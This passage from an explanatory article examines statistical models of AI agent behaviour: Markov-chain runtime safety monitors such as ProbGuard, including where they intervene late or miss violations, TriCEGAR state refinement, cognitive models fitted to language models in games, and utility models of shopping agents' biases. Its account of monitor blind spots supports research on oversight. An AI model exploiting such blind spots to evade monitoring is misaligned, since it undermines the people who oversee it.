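With θ at 0.9, the monitor doesn't intervene in this state in any of the 1,000 runs. With θ at 0.95, it intervenes in all of them, although 920 would have stayed safe. If the designer added a predicate for finished cooking, the monitor with θ at 0.9 would intervene only in the 100 runs with the forgotten stove.

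The monitor may still intervene later, when the agent walks out with the stove on. If half the runs that reach that state end in a violation, the predicted risk there is 50%, and the alarm comes one step late. That may be soon enough for a forgotten stove, but if the step after the merged state is itself the violation, such as deleting a database, the monitor misses it.

Comparing the chain's overall violation rate with the log's would not reveal the error. When a chain is fitted without smoothing to complete runs that share a starting state, it visits each state as often, on average, as the logged runs did. Its predicted violation rate from the starting state therefore exactly equals the observed rate, however much memory the agent has. A test for memory like TraceToChain's would reveal the error only if the two histories also differed in the abstract states just before this one.

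### Warning times in driving scenarios

Wang and Sun ran the driving test in the Apollo simulator, whose driving software combines neural networks with hand-written control logic and has no language model. In seven scenarios that lead to traffic violations or collisions, they measured how long before the event ProbGuard first raised an alarm.

At θ = 0.3, where the monitor raises an alarm only when the predicted risk exceeds 70%, warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead, with a median of 6.22. The false-alarm rate on safe runs was zero at this setting, 75% at θ = 0.5 and 100% at θ = 0.7. The longest warning in the paper, 38.66 seconds, comes from the 0.7 setting, where every safe run also triggered an alarm, so it is weak evidence that the monitor can predict danger early. The safe runs covered only six scenarios. If these count as six independent trials, zero false alarms is compatible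 with a true rate as high as 39%.

REDriver, an older monitor, measures how far quantities such as speed and distance are from values that would break a rule. At its most sensitive setting, it warned earlier than ProbGuard at θ = 0.3 in three scenarios, later in two and at the same time in two. A fair ranking would compare the monitors at equal false-alarm rates.

In three of the seven scenarios, ProbGuard's warning time was identical at all three thresholds. The predicted probability of staying safe must therefore have fallen from at least 0.7 to below 0.3 in a single step, or been below 0.3 from the start. The alarm would have come at the same moment whether the true probability was 0.29 or 0.01, so warning times can't show that the predicted probabilities are accurate.

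Wang and Sun describe the probabilities as well calibrated. In their left-turn example, the chain estimates a slow-moving car's collision risk at 47.15% with nobody in the way and 56.78% with a vehicle ahead that has priority. The difference is in the expected direction, but checking either figure against actual collisions takes many runs. With 30 runs, a proportion near one half has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, roughly the size of the gap between the two figures.

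### Halting and re-prompting a household agent

The household test used GPT-4o-mini on tasks from SafeAgentBench, a benchmark for simulated robots. Without a monitor, the agent broke a safety rule in 40.63% of runs and completed the task in 59.38%. These figures add up to 100% after rounding, so every run seems to have ended in one of these two ways. The last two columns of the table show how much of each remained under ProbGuard.

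| Response to an alarm | θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks | Unsafe runs, share of baseline | Completed tasks, share of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% | 100% | 100% |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 72% | 82% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 53% | 69% |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 13% | 34% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 6% | 18% |
| Re-prompt | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 35% | 80% |

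The strictest halting rule reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but it also stopped more than four in five of the tasks that the agent would otherwise have completed. Re-prompting reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the completions. Halting runs at random at the start would reduce unsafe behaviour and completions by the same proportion. Every halting threshold reduced unsafe behaviour proportionally more than completions, by a wide margin at 0.7 and a narrow one at 0.3, so the abstract states help predict violations.

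The same figures allow a rough check of the probabilities. At θ = 0.3, halting prevented violations in 11.5% of runs and lost completions in 10.4%. If the monitored runs were otherwise like the baseline ones, about 52% of the halted runs would have ended in a violation. ProbGuard halts at this setting only when the predicted risk is above 70%, so with correct probabilities the share should have been at least 70%. The gap suggests that the chain overestimated risk in the states with the highest predicted risk, although chance differences between the two sets of runs could explain part of it. Such an overestimate matters to an operator who uses the probabilities to decide how much risk to accept, but not to one who only wants to rank states by danger.

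Re-prompting gave the best balance, but it is hard to know how much the chain contributed, because an alert that mentions the stove might help whenever it arrives. An experimenter could test this by giving the same alert at the start of every task, or at random steps, and comparing the results. Wang and Sun also fitted each household chain to 30 earlier attempts at the same task, so the results apply to repeated tasks and provide little evidence about new ones.

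In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour in agents. They call runtime monitoring the most mature method of enforcement, but say its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. They attribute the 65.37% reduction to a single study, and they give seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest grade of certainty. They also describe an experiment with tool-using agents in which blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks completed both safely and correctly in most settings.

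Finding the exact step where a run goes wrong is harder than raising an alarm sometime before a violation. *ProMAS* (Zhao et al., 2026) uses Markov transitions to forecast errors in groups of cooperating agents. On Who&When, a benchmark for locating such errors, it had a step-level accuracy of 22.97% after processing 27% of the reasoning logs.

### How interventions change the data

ProbGuard fits its chains to runs collected before deployment, without a monitor, and doesn't update them afterwards. Once the monitor alerts an agent, the agent is in a situation that isn't in the log. It has just read a warning about the stove, but the predicates haven't changed, so the table still gives a 14% risk.

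This makes the chain hard to check after deployment. Suppose 5% of alerted runs end in a violation. The risk may have been 14% until the alert reduced it, or it may have been 5% all along. Halting a run leaves even less evidence, because nobody learns how the run would have ended. If a monitor always intervenes in a state, its logs do not identify what the risk there would be without intervention.

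Refitting the chain to monitored runs can make matters worse. Suppose the risk is 14% without an alert and 5% with one, and the user tolerates 10%. The first chain predicts 14%, so the monitor issues alerts. A chain refitted to the new log predicts 5%, so the alerts stop and the risk returns to 14%. The next refit switches the alerts back on. If the monitor halts runs, the log also lacks the later parts of dangerous runs, so each new chain has less data on the states closest to a violation.

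The usual remedy is a controlled Markov chain, which has separate transition probabilities for each action of a controller. Here the controller is the monitor, which either alerts or does nothing. *Offline Estimation of Controlled Markov Chains* (2022) derives how much logged data such estimates need, which depends on how quickly the process mixes, or loses the influence of its starting point. The log also has to contain both actions in each state of interest. In a simulator, a developer can arrange this by suppressing a random half of the alerts and recording the chain's prediction each time. The developer can then check the predictions against the outcomes in the suppressed half, and measure the effect of alerting by comparing outcomes between the two halves. Estimating a risk of about 10% to within 3 points would take around 400 unalerted runs that reached the state in question.

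### Refining the states with TriCEGAR

*ProbGuard* names better abstraction as future work. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) proposes learning the abstract states from the log as the leaves of a decision tree. The tree splits recorded situations by simple predicates, such as whether the tests have passed or whether a step counter is above some value. Each split uses the predicate that most reduces the entropy of the agent's next action.

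In the stove example, suppose the agent leaves the kitchen next in 2% of runs where it is still cooking and 62% of runs where it has finished. The entropy of "leaves or stays" is 0.40 bits in the merged state and averages 0.22 bits after a split on finished cooking. The tree would probably make that split if the log records whether the cooking is finished. But if the agent always wipes the counter before leaving or staying, the split doesn't reduce the entropy of the next action, and the dangerous history stays hidden in the merged state.

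A second stage is meant to find states that the tree left too coarse. It adapts counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a method from program verification. *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (Chadha and Viswanathan, 2008) describes the method as a cycle. A checker searches a coarse model for a way it could break the rule. If the real system can't behave that way, the counterexample is invalid, and the method splits the states that produced it. The cycle repeats until it yields a proof that the rule holds or a valid counterexample. The paper also extends the method to probabilistic systems, which had lacked a suitable notion of counterexample.

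TriCEGAR has no exact description of the agent to check against, so it treats a counterexample as spurious if no logged run supports its steps. This check can catch a merged state that makes an unobserved sequence look possible. It would not catch the merged state in the stove example, because runs with either history sometimes end in a violation, so the log supports every path and only the probabilities are wrong. Koohestani and colleagues plan a version that splits the states contributing most to the probability of violation, but so far their prototype only learns the initial tree and does not refine it.

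Koohestani and colleagues tried the prototype on an agent that reads and writes files, using 1,000 ordinary runs made of random operations and 1,000 with anomalies added. The prototype flagged runs that were improbable under the fitted model. It detected runs of abnormal length and runs with an unusual ratio of reads to writes, but the ratio check also produced many false positives. They suspect that some of the model's states were too general, which the refinement step should correct, but they had not built that step.

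TriCEGAR also differs from ProbGuard in how it calculates risk. It estimates the next state separately for each tool the agent might use, then reports the lowest probability of failure over all possible choices of tools. Koohestani and colleagues suggest a warning when this figure exceeds a threshold, but it is the risk only if the agent makes the safest choices. An agent that has forgotten the stove could still switch it off, so its lowest probability of failure may be close to zero. Using the highest probability of failure would be more cautious.

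Splitting states reduces misspecification but leaves less data in each state. With 30 runs, as in ProbGuard's experiments, only about three would have the dangerous history. If the true risk of a violation after that history is 62%, there is a 5% chance that none of the three runs ends in one. Koohestani and colleagues warn that trees can overfit small logs, and they recommend limiting the tree's size and checking it against held-out runs.

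## Cognitive models fitted to language models playing games

The Markov chains in TraceToChain and ProbGuard describe which step tends to follow which, but not how an agent learns from results. Psychologists developed models of such learning to explain people's choices in simple games, and now fit them to the recorded choices of language models. The learning models' parameters have psychological names, such as the learning rate, which sets how far one new result shifts the player's expectations, and choice noise, which sets how often the player departs from the option it values most. A misspecified model can predict the wrong choices and also lead researchers to credit the player with reasoning it doesn't do.

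### An inspection game and four candidate models

In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used these models to study mentalization, the ability to infer what others believe and intend and to act on it. Their inspection game has 150 rounds. In each round, an employee decides whether to work or shirk, and an employer decides whether to inspect. Working is the better choice if an inspection is more likely than not. The employees were 67 people and 399 runs of four language models: GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The employer was always the same program, which adapted to the employee's choices.

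The language models saw the rules and the last ten rounds. In some runs, a different prompt made them predict the employer's move before choosing their own. GPT-5 played only with the ordinary prompt because it already reasons before answering.

Sohail and colleagues fitted four models to each group. In two of them, the player has a belief q, the probability that the employer will not inspect.

- **Reinforcement learning** ignores the employer. The value V of an action changes by η(R − V) after a payoff R, where η is the learning rate.
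- **Fictitious play** tracks the employer. The belief q changes by η(o − q), where o is 1 if the employer did not inspect and 0 otherwise.
- **Influence play** adds a term κ(a − Q) to that change. Here a is 1 if the player worked and 0 otherwise, and Q is how likely the player thinks the employer considered this. A player who works more than expected therefore anticipates fewer inspections. With κ = 0 this is fictitious play.
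- **The no-learning reference** gives each player a constant probability of working.

In fictitious play and influence play, the probability of working is σ(15β(2 − 4q)), which is above one half when q is below one half. A higher inverse temperature β means less noise in the choices.

Sohail and colleagues chose between the models by estimating how well each would predict a choice left out of the fitting, given the rounds before it. They added up each model's log-probabilities for the left-out choices and compared the totals.

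Influence play fit best for people and for GPT-5. With the ordinary prompt, reinforcement learning fit best for DeepSeek and GPT-4.1, and no learning model fit better than the reference for Gemini. When the language models had to predict the employer's move first, fictitious play fit best for DeepSeek, and influence play fit best for GPT-4.1 and Gemini. Sohail and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards more sophisticated reasoning. But the prompt itself makes the language models predict and then respond, a sequence that both fictitious play and influence play include. Gemini's predictions were also significantly worse than chance, even though influence play, the most sophisticated candidate, fit its behaviour best.

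### Simulating the winners

Sohail and colleagues then ran a posterior predictive check, which simulates data from a fitted model and compares chosen features with the real data. For each group's winning model, they drew 2,000 sets of parameter values from the posterior, the distribution of values that remain plausible after fitting. They used each set to simulate a dataset with as many players and rounds as the real one. The simulated players responded to their own simulated past rather than the recorded one.

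For every simulated dataset, they calculated the group mean of three features: the probability of working, the switch rate (how often players changed their choice from one round to the next) and the payoff, scaled to run from 0 to 1. They then subtracted the real group mean from each simulated one, which gave 2,000 discrepancies for each feature. They accepted a feature as reproduced if more than 97.5% of its discrepancies lay within 0.05 of zero, rejected it if fewer than 2.5% did, and otherwise left it undecided.

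Each pair of figures in the table gives the real mean followed by the simulated mean, and a tick marks acceptance. The third column gives the winner's lead over the no-learning reference, with its standard error. The last column, which is not from the paper, gives the switch rate of a player who works with the observed probability p in every round, regardless of what happened before. That rate is 2p(1 − p).

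| Player | Winner | Lead in nats | Works | Switches | Payoff | Switches without learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Influence play | 60 (26) | 0.336 / 0.352 ✓ | 0.455 / 0.479 ✓ | 0.545 / 0.524 ✓ | 0.45 |
| GPT-5 | Influence play | 1,153 (40) | 0.343 / 0.324 ✓ | 0.531 / 0.426 | 0.533 / 0.516 ✓ | 0.45 |
| GPT-4.1 | Reinforcement learning | 148 (29) | 0.048 / 0.591 | 0.044 / 0.091 | 0.371 / 0.518 | 0.09 |
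| GPT-4.1, predicting first | Influence play | 721 (34) | 0.466 / 0.436 ✓ | 0.696 / 0.687 ✓ | 0.556 / 0.521 ✓ | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek | Reinforcement learning | 100 (25) | 0.014 / 0.662 | 0.004 / 0.066 | 0.359 / 0.542 | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek, predicting first | Fictitious play | 2,307 (48) | 0.396 / 0.342 | 0.393 / 0.396 ✓ | 0.502 / 0.530 ✓ | 0.48 |
| Gemini, predicting first | Influence play | 1,270 (51) | 0.234 / 0.261 ✓ | 0.223 / 0.292 | 0.448 / 0.465 ✓ | 0.36 |

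The worst failure was for DeepSeek with the ordinary prompt. DeepSeek shirked in almost every round, but the players simulated from its fitted model worked in two rounds out of three. Yet that fitted model predicted DeepSeek's recorded choices very well, giving them a typical probability of about 95%. The winning model for people gave their choices a typical probability of only 54%, but it passed all three checks.

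DeepSeek's result probably arose because prediction uses the recorded history. DeepSeek hardly ever worked, so the cognitive model had no record of good results from working and correctly predicted more shirking. In a simulation, some players try working by chance, find that it earns more and continue, whereas DeepSeek didn't explore in this way.

The no-learning reference lost the comparison for DeepSeek but would probably have passed the check. A player with a constant 1.4% chance of working matches DeepSeek's rate of working by construction. It switches in about 3% of rounds, which is within the tolerance. It would also earn about the same payoff as DeepSeek because it nearly always shirks.

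GPT-5's result is less clear. Influence play predicts its choices far better than the reference does, so it captures something about when GPT-5 chooses to work. But GPT-5 switched in 53% of rounds, while the players simulated from the model switched in only 43%. Even a player who never learns comes closer, at 45%. Sohail and colleagues expected a higher κ, the weight on second-order beliefs, to produce more switching. The winning model therefore fails to reproduce the behaviour most closely tied to the reasoning it is supposed to demonstrate.

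For people, matching the observed switch rate is weaker evidence for a model than it seems. If everyone worked at the same constant rate and learned nothing, they would switch in 45% of rounds, almost exactly the observed figure. The switch rate is more informative for GPT-4.1 when it predicts first, because a constant rate of working produces at most 50% switching, while influence play correctly produces about 69%.

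The tolerance of 0.05 is also loose for rare behaviour. DeepSeek switched in 0.4% of rounds, so a fitted model that switched ten times as often would pass. For payoffs, the tolerance accepts a range 0.1 wide, about half the distance between the lowest and highest group means in the table.

### What group means leave out

A group mean, like an average success rate, can match the data even when the model is wrong about individual players. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from 60 people playing a two-armed bandit, a game in which a player repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown chances of a reward. The simulated average learning curve lay well within the error bounds of the real one. But about three people varied their choices more in the early rounds than the model predicted, and about five began by mostly choosing the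 worse option. Fitting these early choices raised the noise parameter, which made the model's later choices slightly worse than the real ones.

Differences between players matter less for language models, because all the players in a group are runs of the same AI model with the same prompt. Sohail and colleagues found that the fitted parameters hardly varied between runs. People with a higher κ switched more and earned more, which supports the intended meaning of κ. Sohail and colleagues consider this test uninterpretable for the language models because the models' estimates varied so little.

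A bigger gap is that the overall switch rate doesn't show how a player reacts to particular events. Suppose the employer inspects in half the rounds. One player switches after 80% of inspections and 20% of other rounds, and another does the reverse. Both have a switch rate of 50%, but they react to inspections in opposite ways. An operator who wants to know how an agent responds to oversight would need separate switch rates after inspections and after other rounds. An analyst can calculate both from the 2,000 simulated datasets without collecting new data.

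### Beating the other candidates

Model comparison measures only relative fit, so one candidate comes first even if all of them are badly wrong. Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin (2017) therefore argued in *The Importance of Falsification in Computational Cognitive Modeling* that researchers should also test the top-ranked model's absolute fit by simulating it, and reject it if it can't produce the behaviour they want to explain.

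A model with the wrong mechanism may still predict well. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) gives a deliberately crude example of a model for a bandit task in which the better option changes halfway through. The model picks an option at random at the start and keeps choosing it with a fixed probability. It predicts choices reasonably well because players often repeat their previous choice, but when it is used to simulate a player, it never adapts to the change.

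In a second game in Sohail and colleagues' study, people, DeepSeek and GPT-5 played rock-paper-scissors against programs of three levels of sophistication. For GPT-5, a model called ToMk beat CHASE, in which the player keeps revising its belief about the opponent's level, but the two fitted GPT-5's choices about equally well before the penalty for extra parameters. Sohail and colleagues still used CHASE to estimate what GPT-5 believed about its opponents, because ToMk doesn't provide such beliefs.

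By that reading, GPT-5 adapted correctly to all three opponents, and its scores rose as the opponents became more sophisticated. But the analysis excluded the 45% of rounds in which no belief was dominant. Among players of the same kind, those who adapted correctly more often did not score significantly higher. The scores are direct evidence that GPT-5 plays well against sophisticated opponents, but the claims about its beliefs depend on CHASE being right.

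### A noise parameter stuck at its limit

Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, fitted a learning model to DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 in two-armed bandits. They ran each language model through 200 games of 100 rounds in each of eight conditions. In half the conditions both arms paid out 25% of the time, and in the rest one arm paid out 75% of the time and the other 25%. The conditions also differed in their sampling settings, which control how randomly a language model picks its words.

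The model is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, in which the value V of the chosen arm changes by η(r − V) after a reward r of 0 or 1. The probability of choosing arm Y is σ(β(V_Y − V_X)), where σ is the logistic function. When the arms were equally good, the average learning rates (η) were between 0.09 and 0.22 and the inverse temperatures (β) between 4.9984 and 4.9991. Wang and colleagues conclude that language models learn slowly and choose almost deterministically.

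But they had capped β at 5 in advance, so these estimates mainly reflect the cap. If one arm has reached its true value of 0.25 and the other is still at its starting value of zero, the model chooses the better-looking arm with probability σ(1.25), or 78%, even at the cap. Under the strictest sampling settings, DeepSeek and Gemini switched after only 3% of unrewarded rounds. A model that leaves its preferred arm in more than one round in five can't reproduce this.

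A much higher β might fit, but so might a tendency to repeat the last choice regardless of its value. The two explanations predict different reactions when an arm stops giving rewards. Wang and colleagues first describe the extreme β as genuine and not an effect of the boundary, but in suggesting future work they leave open whether it reflects misspecification and propose adding repetition and formatting errors to the model. They also generated posterior predictive choices but report no comparison between simulated and real switching.

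Changing the language model's sampling temperature had little effect on the inverse temperature β, which is a separate parameter. The main exception was Gemini at the highest sampling temperature with unequal arms, where β fell to 0.93. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) also found no significant change in its fitted parameters when the sampling temperature changed.

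### Parameter and model recovery

The data may also be unable to determine a parameter even when the model is right. Parameter recovery tests for this. Before interpreting an estimate, the analyst simulates players with known parameter values, fits the model to their choices and compares the estimates with the known values. In model recovery, the analyst simulates data from each candidate model and checks whether the comparison picks the model that produced the data. TraceToChain's validation on simulated runs was a recovery test of this kind.

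Ostwald and colleagues ran both tests for a bandit in which one button pays with probability s and the other with probability 1 − s. Each simulated player completed ten games of 30 rounds. In their Rescorla–Wagner model, the player's estimate x of the probability that the right-hand button will pay changes by η(r − x) after each round, where r is 1 if pressing the right-hand button paid or pressing the left-hand one didn't, and 0 otherwise. The player decides on the button that looks better, but post-decision noise makes it press the other one with probability ε. At ε = 0.5, the presses are random.

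The fitting recovered learning rates between 0.1 and 0.3 well if ε was below 0.4. For most learning rates above 0.5, the average estimate was about the same whatever the true value. When η is above 0.5, the player chooses whichever button the last result favoured, because the new x is at least η if that was the right button and at most 1 − η if it was the left. Players with learning rates of 0.6 and 0.9 therefore make identical decisions, so data from this game can't distinguish learning rates in that range.

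High noise causes a different problem. Suppose two learning rates lead to different decisions in 30 of the 300 rounds. The expected difference in log-likelihood is

30·(1 − 2ε)·log((1 − ε)/ε).

This is 53 nats at ε = 0.1, which is easily enough to separate the two. At ε = 0.4375 it is 0.9 nats, so a wide range of learning rates fits nearly as well as the true one.

Model recovery fails at the same point. When Ostwald and colleagues simulated Rescorla–Wagner players with ε at 0.4375, the comparison selected a model of purely random choice. Over 300 rounds, the true model's expected advantage in log-likelihood is about 2.3 nats, plus roughly one more from fitting chance patterns. Their criterion subtracts half the logarithm of 300 for each parameter, or 5.7 nats for two. At ε = 0.375, the next lower value they tried, the advantage is 9.5 nats, which exceeds the penalty. If a comparison selects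 random choice, the player may still be learning, but too noisily to detect in a log of that length.

Language models often have the opposite problem of rarely changing their choices, which also makes it hard to tell how they learn. DeepSeek switched less than once per 150-round game on average, leaving very few switches for estimating a learning rate.

*Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) reports poor parameter recovery for simulated players whose choices combine several components with known weights. When the weight on learning is zero, the learning rate has no effect on choices. When the weight was low, estimates of both the weight and the learning rate could be poor even though the fitted model came from the right family. In a small pilot with another task, the model with the highest likelihood on held-out choices was not always the one that had generated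 the data.

### Choices that separate two models

An experimenter can sometimes remove such an ambiguity by changing the game. Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2025) did this in *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models*, with 1,200 runs of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral. The language models first learned about options in fixed pairs or groups of three, with feedback on every option. Then they chose between options in new pairings, without feedback.

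Suppose one pair of options pays $20 and $18, and another pays $15 and $12. One player learns the amounts, and another learns only which option is better in each pair. Both choose the $20 and $15 options, so their logs from the first phase could be identical. When later offered a choice between the $18 and $15 options, the first player takes the $18 option, but the second takes the $15 option because it was the better one in its original pair.

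The language models tended towards the second pattern, especially when the prompt stated how the results in each round compared. In one of the five tasks, a player who always maximised its reward would have chosen the option with the better relative record in 62.5% of the new pairings. The language models chose it in 72.1% with a neutral prompt and 92.6% when the prompt included the comparisons. Across all five tasks, including the comparisons raised accuracy in the learning phase from 74.6% to 81.5% but lowered it in the new pairings from 77.1% to 73.4%.

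Hayes and colleagues conclude that a simple reinforcement-learning model that encodes both relative and absolute results describes the choices well. Because the prompt affects the balance between relative and absolute encoding, that balance is a property of the agent including its prompt, and an analyst would need to estimate it again if the prompt changed.

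## Utility models fitted to agents' choices

A utility model gives each option a fixed value and explains choices by comparing the values. Unlike a learning model, it does not take the agent's past experience into account. Economists use utility models to predict demand, and AI researchers use them to infer language models' preferences from their choices. *AI Behavioral Science* (Jackson, Mei and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual justification, which is that if an AI system acts as if it were maximising some objective, an analyst can predict what it will do in new situations, whether or not it really maximises anything. This works only if the same objective still describes the system in the new situation.

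### Value plus noise

An agent that faces the same two options twice may choose differently, so fixed values alone can't fit the data. Random-utility models therefore give option i a utility of V_i + ε_i, where V_i is its fixed value and ε_i is random noise drawn separately for each choice. The agent picks the option with the highest utility.

The logit model uses a noise distribution (the Gumbel) that leads to a simple formula:

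P(i) = exp(V_i) / Σ_j exp(V_j).

With two options this is σ(V_x − V_y), the logistic curve that METR uses for success. A Thurstonian model uses Gaussian noise and can give each option its own amount of it. With means μ and variances σ²,

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In both models only differences count. Adding 10 to every value changes no prediction, so a value of 3 means nothing on its own.

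### Fitting utilities to language models' answers

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted a Thurstonian model to each of 23 language models. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked each language model which of two it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They typically asked each question ten times and in both orders. Because there are 124,750 possible pairs, they used an algorithm to choose which to ask about, concentrating on outcomes with similar fitted utilities and few comparisons so far. The data were answers to single questions, not the actions of an agent working through a task.

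The fitted utilities were tested for accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which they correctly predicted the outcome the language model preferred. Mazeika and colleagues show in a chart that accuracy rose steadily with the scale of the language model. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the procedure with seven newer language models and four subjects, and reports a mean accuracy of 94.4% over the 28 fits (range 88.9% to 100%).

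These are good results for a ranking, but accuracy is a lenient test of the probabilities, because a model that predicts 95% when the true figure is 55% still gets the pair right. The held-out pairs also use the same question format as the pairs used for fitting. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest language models named the option with the highest fitted utility only a little over 60% of the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports high held-out accuracy, but it also reports a gap between the fitted utilities and the language models' behaviour.

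Some of the best-known findings also depend on a curve fitted to the utilities. To compare lives in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a·ln(N) + b to the utility of N lives in each country, then calculated how many lives in one country were worth one in another. For GPT-4o, the rate was roughly ten American lives to one Japanese life. Because the curve is logarithmic in N, small errors in utility produce large errors in the rate. For example, if ten times as many lives raise utility by 0.5, an error of 0.2 in utility changes the rate by a factor of 2.5.

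Mazeika and colleagues tested whether presentation affected the results by translating the questions, adding typing errors, rephrasing them, relabelling the options and placing them after long software logs. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, utilities stayed highly correlated across these variants. But every variant forced a choice between two outcomes. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reran the country comparison with and without a neutral answer. A hierarchy of countries appeared when the format forced a preference, and the paper concludes that models largely construct such answers in response to the format and that the answers do not reveal stable preferences. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) raises the same doubt about numerical judgments and examines whether a single stable utility function measured in dollars can reproduce their averages.

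The order of the options matters too. When two outcomes were close in value, GPT-4o often answered "A" whichever outcome came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often answered "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference in a forced choice. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it consistently took the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into a 50–50 preference, and it gave much better held-out accuracy.

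That defence of the ranking is persuasive, but 50% is still a wrong prediction of GPT-4o's answer in either order. GPT-4o always takes the $3,000 when the money comes first and never when it comes second, so anyone who asks the question once gets the full effect of the order.

### Position, price and nudges in an online shop

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, measured such effects in agents that shop. They gave agents based on 17 AI models two product pages in separate browser tabs and told them to put the best product in the cart. Their software could alter a page before the agent saw it, for instance by adding the nudge "This product is a best seller!" under the title. They ran more than 80,000 trials, and 30 people made 1,500 choices between the same products.

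The products in the original 50 pairs differed in rating and price. In a second set the ratings matched, and in a third the software also made the prices equal. The table gives effects in percentage points for five of the AI models and for people. An effect of +20 means a product with the feature is 20 points more likely to be chosen than one without it. Figures in brackets are not statistically significant.

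| | Viewed first, original pairs | Viewed first, ratings and prices matched | Higher rated | Cheaper, original pairs | Cheaper, ratings matched | Nudged, original pairs | Nudged, ratings and prices matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16.7 | (−5.1) | 61.8 | 24.5 | 75.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | (−9.2) | −23.5 | 46.7 | 32.5 | (20.4) | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | (−2.0) | −47.4 | 48.8 | 33.8 | 75.1 | 31.2 | 55.8 |
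| Llama 4 Maverick | (5.2) | (−12.8) | 64.7 | 30.2 | 93.2 | (1.4) | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 88.8 | 92.7 | (2.9) | (−0.9) | (1.3) | (0.5) | (0.0) |
| People | (4.0) | – | (5.0) | (9.4) | – | 9.9 | – |

Most agents chose mainly by rating. When ratings were equal, many chose by price, and when both were equal, nudges and position had much more influence. GPT-4.1 Nano responded only to position. When ratings were equal, position had a significant effect on 13 of the 17 AI models, and 12 of those favoured the product they viewed second. The strongest nudge was a claim that the product was the top pick of Wirecutter, a review site.

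A simple utility function cannot fully describe these results. Cherep and colleagues found that the effect of price was closer to a threshold than proportional to the discount. Once a product was clearly cheaper, further reductions made little difference. The weights also changed with the instructions. When the prompt described a user who valued expert recommendations highly, agents followed the expert nudge almost every time and largely ignored rating and price. Weights estimated from agents with no information about the user would not predict those choices.

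Cherep and colleagues used a linear formula for the probability of choice in their main analysis. As a check, they also fitted a logit model, and its average effects correlated at about 0.93 with the linear ones. The average effects therefore depend little on the formula, though either formula could still be wrong for a particular kind of pair.

### Leaving out the order

Suppose an agent chooses product A over product B in 95% of runs when the page lists A first and in 45% when it lists A second. A log with 500 runs in each order contains 700 choices of A out of 1,000. A utility model that omits order predicts 70%, which matches the overall rate in the log exactly and will also match the rate in runs held back at random.

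Suppose a shop lists A first for everyone. The agent buys B in 5% of runs, but the model predicts 30%. If the shop lists A second, the agent buys B more often than A, although the model still predicts a clear majority for A. The model would pass a posterior predictive check on A's share across both orders but badly fail the same check on each order separately.

A logit model can include order by adding a bonus c to the value of the product listed first. If v is the difference in value between A and B, then

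v + c = log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 and v − c = log(0.45/0.55) = −0.20,

so v is 1.37 and c is 1.57. Being listed first is worth slightly more to a product than the whole difference between A and B. Over the 1,000 runs, the likelihood-ratio statistic in favour of the added term is about 335, so the error is easy to detect if the log records the order.

With the order effect removed (c set to zero), the agent would choose A 80% of the time, not 70%.

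The effect of the same position bonus in percentage points depends on how much the products differ in value. If two products have equal value, a c of 1.57 means that the agent picks a product 83% of the time when it is listed first and 17% when it is listed second, a difference of 66 points. If one product is better by 5 units of value, moving it from second to first makes the agent pick it only 3 points more often. This may partly explain why position hardly seemed to affect Gemini 2.5 Pro until the products had the same rating and price. An analyst who tests for order effects only on products that differ a lot could conclude that there are none.

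If every page in the log lists A first, the analyst can estimate only the sum v + c, and can't tell how much of the 95% is due to the product and how much to its position. Randomising the order in some runs would separate the two effects.

### Adding and removing an option

Under the logit formula, the ratio of two options' probabilities is exp(V_i − V_j), which doesn't depend on what other options are available. This property, called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, lets an analyst predict choices from menus no agent has seen, but it often fails when some options resemble each other.

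Suppose an agent chooses hotel A 60% of the time and hotel B 40%, and a third hotel, C, nearly identical to B, is added. Logit keeps the ratio of A to B at 3 to 2, so it predicts 43% for A and 29% each for B and C. But if the agent treats B and C as interchangeable, A keeps its 60% and the other two get 20% each. Logit also errs when an option is removed. An analyst who fits it to choices among all three hotels finds a ratio of A to B of 3 to 1, and so predicts 75% for A when C is fully booked, although the true figure is 60%.

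One can test independence by offering options A and B with and without a third option, in random order, and comparing how often the agent picks A among the runs in which it picks A or B. With 400 runs of each menu, a change from 60% to 75% would be more than four standard errors. Cherep and colleagues ran 20 sets of three products and found that rating and price again had large effects, but testing independence would also require offering the same pairs without the third product.

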